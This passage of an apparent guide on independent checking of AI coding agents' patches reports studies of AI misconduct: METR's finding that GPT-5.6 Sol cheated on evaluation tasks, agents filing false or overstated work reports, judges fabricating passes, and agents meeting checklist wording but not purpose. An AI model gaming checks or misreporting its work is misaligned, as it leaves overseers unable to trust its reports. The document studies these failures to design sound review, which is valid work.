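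| Model | The agent assumes that the database always returns records in the same order. Another copy of the model assumes this too and doesn't notice that pages could skip records | Access to a second model, which may be a worse judge |
| Interpretation and checklist | The ticket asks for "recent records first". The agent and the checklist take this to mean recently created, but the requester meant recently edited | The requester's time |
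| Tools and environment | The export test reads a file left over from before the change. It finds all three records, although the new export never wrote them | A separate environment and the work of setting it up |

Separating one of these does not separate the others. For example, a new session would probably repeat the search for callers, but it would still follow a checklist that misreads "recent".

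### Judging in the same conversation

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were more lenient towards work from their own conversation. In one experiment, a model wrote a patch for a SWE-bench issue and rated its correctness in the same response, in the next turn, or in a new conversation where the user presented the patch without saying who wrote it.

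Ratings given in a new conversation separated patches that passed the tests from those that failed with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the rating came in the next turn of the original conversation, and to 0.89 when it came in the same response as the patch. This means the ratings put a passing and a failing patch in the wrong order in about 1% of pairs in a new conversation and about 10% in the original one. Ratings in the original conversation were higher mainly for incorrect patches, which a merge gate is meant to stop.

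The 0.99 isn't comparable with the figures from the checklist studies, because it pools patches for different issues, all of which a weaker model had failed to solve.

A second experiment used code comments that told the model to do something unsafe, such as running a command without checking its input. The researchers kept only the patches that followed these instructions, then asked the model whether to approve them. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when judging it in its own conversation.

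A model's rating of a patch depended on whether the patch appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier work. Telling the model in a new conversation that it had written the patch typically changed the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. Giving the model more room to reason didn't reliably help.

Even that mattered much less when another model had written the patch. Khullar and colleagues inserted such patches into the conversation as if the judge had produced them, and the AUROC was 0.99 again. This is a problem for the test on past changes described earlier, because those patches come from other people and models. A judge that works inside the author agent's session could do well on them and still be lenient towards the agent's next patch, so the team would also have to test it on patches that the agent writes in the same session.

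The experiments used short exchanges and models from 2025 or earlier, so the effect may differ in a long session with a current agent. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found a smaller effect when it tested reviewers on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed each piece either in the session that had produced it or in a new one. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were right, was 27.1% in the original session and 28.6% in the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

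The comparison is confounded because the reviewer in the new session also didn't see the original request. The work has a single author, and the records for Claude's reviews lack the model's raw output. The errors were also planted, which may matter because Khullar and colleagues found that models were most lenient when judging what they had just written.

A new session is still worth using because a judge that reads only the patch costs about half a cent, so continuing the old conversation to benefit from prompt caching saves little. Anthropic recommends running the final check in a fresh context once the work seems finished, so that the assumptions behind the code don't influence the verdict.

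### Using a different model

A new session doesn't remove mistakes that come from the model itself, and a model from another company often makes the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

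Models from the same company gave the same wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself. It marked a wrong answer as correct if it had chosen the same one.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Neither study tested code review, and newer models have since replaced the ones they used. They still show that using a model from a different company isn't enough to make a judge independent.

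Two studies of review suggest that a second model can help, but that its ability matters at least as much as its origin. In Song's experiment, two Claude reviews in new sessions together found 42.7% of the planted errors. One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%, but this wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

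In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write programs for 116 medium and hard programming problems. A reviewer then read each program without running it and returned it either unchanged or corrected. The researchers ran hidden tests on the final program to check whether it was right.

| Writer | Reviewer | Programs that passed | Fixed by the reviewer | Broken by the reviewer | Cost per task |
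|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | – | – | $0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 91.4% | – | – | $0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.38 |

Claude was a useful reviewer of GPT-5.5's programs, but GPT-5.5's reviews made Claude's programs worse. Xiang and colleagues recommend having Claude review GPT-5.5 and not the reverse. In their results, though, Claude working alone passed slightly more tests than the recommended pair and cost about half as much, so using Claude alone seems an even simpler choice.

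The problems were self-contained, with no repository or checklist, and the reviewer rewrote the program instead of giving a verdict. In a merge gate, a wrong objection would cause a false reject and wouldn't change the code unless the team sent it back to the author agent.

A team should therefore choose a second model by testing candidates on the team's own patches. It should also compare one review from each model with two reviews from the model that does better alone. Otherwise, the team can't tell whether any improvement comes from the second model's independence or its ability.

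### Sharing an interpretation of the task

Several reviewers can agree on the wrong thing if they all start from the same interpretation. The developer who writes Tech Trenches gives an example from a chat product that people can use without logging in. The code treated these visitors as "read-only" and hid the copy, like and dislike buttons from them. Two reviewing agents, one focused on architecture and security and the other on code quality, approved the restriction. Both ran the same model as the agent that wrote the code.

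The developer saw that the read-only rule treated liking a message and copying its text the same way. Liking writes to the database and requires a user account, but copying changes nothing on the server. Once the developer explained this, the model fixed the problem in two lines. The reviewers had checked whether the code applied the rule correctly, but not whether the rule should cover the copy button.

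A different model might have questioned the rule, but it could just as easily have accepted it. It would have been more reliable to agree with the requester, before coding, on an item such as "A visitor who isn't logged in can copy a message". Using separate agents doesn't ensure that the requester agrees to the criteria. Anthropic's evaluator was separate from the generator, but the two agreed on the criteria together.

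Fixing the checklist in advance creates a different risk if the author agent can see it. The agent may satisfy the wording of an item but not its purpose, as with the record button that captured no sound. This is more likely when developers train the agent on checklist results or repeatedly send it back to improve them.

METR's evaluation of an OpenAI model shows how much a measured result can depend on this distinction. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. It normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

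| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure | About 11.3 hours |
| Left those runs out | 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 |
| As success | More than 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in both. R&D World quotes METR as saying it doesn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report. The figures do show that a score can be very misleading if nobody checks how the agent earned it, but not how often an agent would game a checklist, because these were coding tasks with their own rules.

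An agent needs to know the requirements, so the team should show it the checklist items and withhold only the exact inputs that the judge will try, as with repairs.

### Relying on the agent's account of its checks

The weakest evidence is the report from the agent that wrote the change. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and agents. They compared each claim with the record of what the agent had done and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports.

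Most such claims were not inventions. The researchers also studied 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them:

| Kind of claim | Share of the 339 claims |
|---|---|
| Overstated what the work achieved | 69.3% |
| Gave an unsupported cause or a wrong technical rule | 12.4% |
| Misreported a number, an action or the result of a check | 13.3% |
| Credited work or evidence to the wrong source, object or version | 8.3% |

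Claims that misstated the result of a check made up 6.2%, and claims that misstated what the agent had done, or when, made up 3.8%. The shares add up to over 100% because some claims belong to more than one category. The true mix may be different, since users can challenge only what they notice.

In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the wrong repository, and the pull request still lacked the changes. In another, an agent ran Biome, a tool that checks code for errors and formatting, but kept only the line of output saying how many files it had checked. It reported "All clean", but a later run found a formatting error. A judge that reads only the agent's summary could approve the work in both cases.

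Sorting out an admitted error took a median of three more user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time, although some cases took far longer. Reports that admit failure seem more trustworthy than those that claim completion. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, nine final reports were contradicted by the record, and all nine had claimed completion. Several of them said that code worked although its final version had never run. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure.

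A model can find many unsupported claims if it has the full record. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and session records and asked it only to find unfaithful claims, it found 59.7% of them. With instructions based on the categories above, it found 87.0% and raised fewer false alarms. A team could use such a check to decide which reports to examine, but rerunning a test confirms more directly that it passes.

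These studies don't suggest that agents routinely tamper with tests. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) screened 504 steps by four coding agents and confirmed 13 exaggerated claims of success. No agent added a marker to skip a test, and no patch passed the agent's changed tests while failing the originals. In ordinary work, a team should expect agents to exaggerate their success more often than they tamper with tests.

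### When the patch affects its own test

Genuine test output can also mislead, because the test runs the code that the agent has just changed. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) traced how this happened in repairs by two small open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Devstral Small 2.

One task, django-13516, concerned a wrapper that Django uses to print messages. Calling `flush()` normally makes waiting text appear immediately, but on this wrapper it did nothing. Qwen's patch made the wrapper flush the output every time it wrote text, but calling `flush()` still did nothing.

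The official test writes a message, calls `flush()`, writes another message and then checks that the underlying output was flushed at some point. Qwen's patch passed because writing a message had already flushed the output. Gao exposed the fault by clearing the record of flushes after the first message and then calling `flush()`, which didn't flush the output again. The patch also caused an error with output objects that can write text but can't flush it, although these objects had worked before.

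Other edits prevented the tests from running at all. In a repair to pytest, a testing tool for Python, Qwen removed a return value from a function that pytest needs when it starts, so none of the four checks could reach the code they were meant to test. In a Django task, Devstral broke a function that the test runner uses, and the agent claimed success although both test suites had ended without a result. When Gao restored the original function just long enough for the tests to start, they ran and failed.

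Gao studied 118 repair attempts on 31 tasks but didn't estimate how often such faults occur. These faults are most likely when a patch changes code that the test runner or the test's own measurements depend on.

A clean run removes many other problems with the agent's environment:

1. Create a fresh copy of the repository in an environment that the author agent can't access.
2. Apply the patch, but take the tests and their settings from a version that the team has approved.
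3. Run the agreed commands and have a program record the exit code, the output and the number of tests that ran.
4. Treat a missing result as "cannot tell", even if the agent says that the test passed.

This would catch a leftover export file, an edited test or a false report. The fourth step would also stop the Django patch whose tests never ran. It wouldn't catch the `flush()` fault, because that patch passed an unmodified test. For a must-have item, the judge also needs a test of the exact operation. The stub check described earlier can show whether that test is too weak.

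### Judges with tools can fail too

Giving the judge its own tools doesn't guarantee that it will use them properly. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo et al., 2026) is a benchmark in which agents fix bugs while talking to a simulated user. After each turn, a program runs the tests and a model judge writes a verdict. A reviewer model from a different company sees the same evidence and can rewrite the verdict before it takes effect.

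After each batch of runs, the researchers read the records and add newly observed problems to an audit list. The list now has 13 categories, four of which concern agents, judges or reviewers that mishandle evidence. The safeguards in the table are suggestions for a team's own checks.

| Audit category | What it covers | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| `manual_pytest_workaround` | The judge bypassed the official test runner and used its own command | Accept results only from the agreed command |
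| `fabricated_pass` | The judge awarded a pass without a trustworthy test result | Have a program enter the result |
| `model_fake_tests` | The author agent invented or misreported a test result | Run the test again in a clean environment |
| `reviewer_misbehavior` | The reviewer had no evidence for a ruling, went beyond its job, or couldn't be reached when a verdict took effect | Require evidence for every approval and reversal |

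Wu and colleagues' list shows what to look for, but they don't report how often each category occurred. An audit flag also doesn't necessarily mean the final score was wrong.

In the reported results, the reviewer rewrote 40.9% of the judge's decisions. A rewrite may change the evidence or the next message to the simulated user without changing the verdict, so this figure isn't an error rate. In one example, the judge correctly marked a test as failed but cited a return code of zero, which normally means success. The official record showed a different code, so the reviewer corrected the evidence and kept the verdict.

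Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took turns as judge and reviewer. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote 62.4% of Claude's decisions, while Claude rewrote 25.4% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The figures don't show whether this is because GPT-5.6 Sol was the stricter reviewer or because Claude made more mistakes as a judge.

The reviewer didn't rerun the tests, so it relied on the same evidence as the judge. UserSWE addresses part of this problem by not letting the judge override the test runner's results. If an official test passes, for example, the judge can't record it as a failure. A team can apply the same rule to any checklist item that a test can fully settle, and leave the judge to interpret the rest.

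### What self-checks are good for

Self-checks can still be useful. The same Tech Trenches developer describes a serious security flaw in code that an agent had just written. The code didn't check who owned a chat, so any user could write to any other user's chat by changing an identifier in the request. Another instance of the same model found the flaw during review, and it never reached users.

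That reviewer had the specific job of looking for security and architecture problems in the full diff. The agent reviews took several rounds, and the developer counted 32 corrections across 17 pull requests, including some to the way the agent worked and some that a person requested. This is one developer's account, and nobody tested whether a different model would have found more. But it shows that a model can find a serious fault in code that another copy of it wrote, as GPT-5.5 also did when it fixed 21 of its own programs.

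Older studies had less encouraging results. Song cites a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues in which models became less accurate when they tried to correct their answers without outside feedback. Xiang and colleagues cite work by Olausson and colleagues in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama improved their own code only modestly because they were poor at explaining what was wrong with it. Help from a stronger model led to larger improvements.

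Current agents can run builds and tests, which give them the outside feedback that the models Huang and colleagues tested lacked. Newer models can sometimes improve without that feedback. GPT-5.5, for example, gained 12.9 percentage points by only reading its own programs. But Claude gained nothing from reviewing its own work, and the largest improvement again came from a stronger model reviewing a weaker one's work.

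Anthropic recommends that agents check their work throughout a task so that they can fix mistakes before an engineer sees them. This is the best use of self-checks. A failed self-check is usually worth acting on because the agent can investigate it with little effort, but a pass is much weaker evidence and shouldn't be enough to allow a merge.

### Ranking the remedies

The remedies below run from the widest separation to the narrowest:

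| Remedy | Separate conversation | Separate model | Separate interpretation | Separate tools and environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A person checks a sample | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they start from the ticket | Yes, if they run the patch elsewhere |
| 2. A different model judges in a new session | Yes | Partly, since models share errors | No | No |
| 3. The evidence comes from a clean run that the agent can't edit | No | No | No | Mostly |
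| 4. The checklist is final before coding starts | No | No | Yes, if the requester approves it | No |
| 5. The same model judges in a new session | Yes | No | No | No |

The last three remedies each separate only one thing. The clean run comes first among them because its results don't depend on how leniently a model judges. The fixed checklist ranks above the new session because a judge with no memory of the coding will still apply a mistaken checklist item. No study has compared all five remedies, so this order is based only on what each one separates.

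Teams should adopt them in a different order because some take much more effort than others. Starting a new session takes almost no effort, and most teams can use their existing CI system for a clean run, so these two should come first for any patch that a checklist might block or approve. Approval by the requester makes sense for changes that could do real harm. A different model is worth adding if the team's own tests show that it finds faults the current judge misses without rejecting many more correct patches.

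Checking a sample by hand also shows whether the other remedies are working. The reviewer should choose at random from the patches that passed, read the ticket before the checklist, and run each patch before looking at the judge's verdicts. If 5% of accepted patches are wrong, a random sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰), and a sample of 45 has about a 90% chance. The reviewer still has to recognise the fault. Sampling also doesn't protect users from wrong patches outside the sample, so a person needs to check every high-risk patch.
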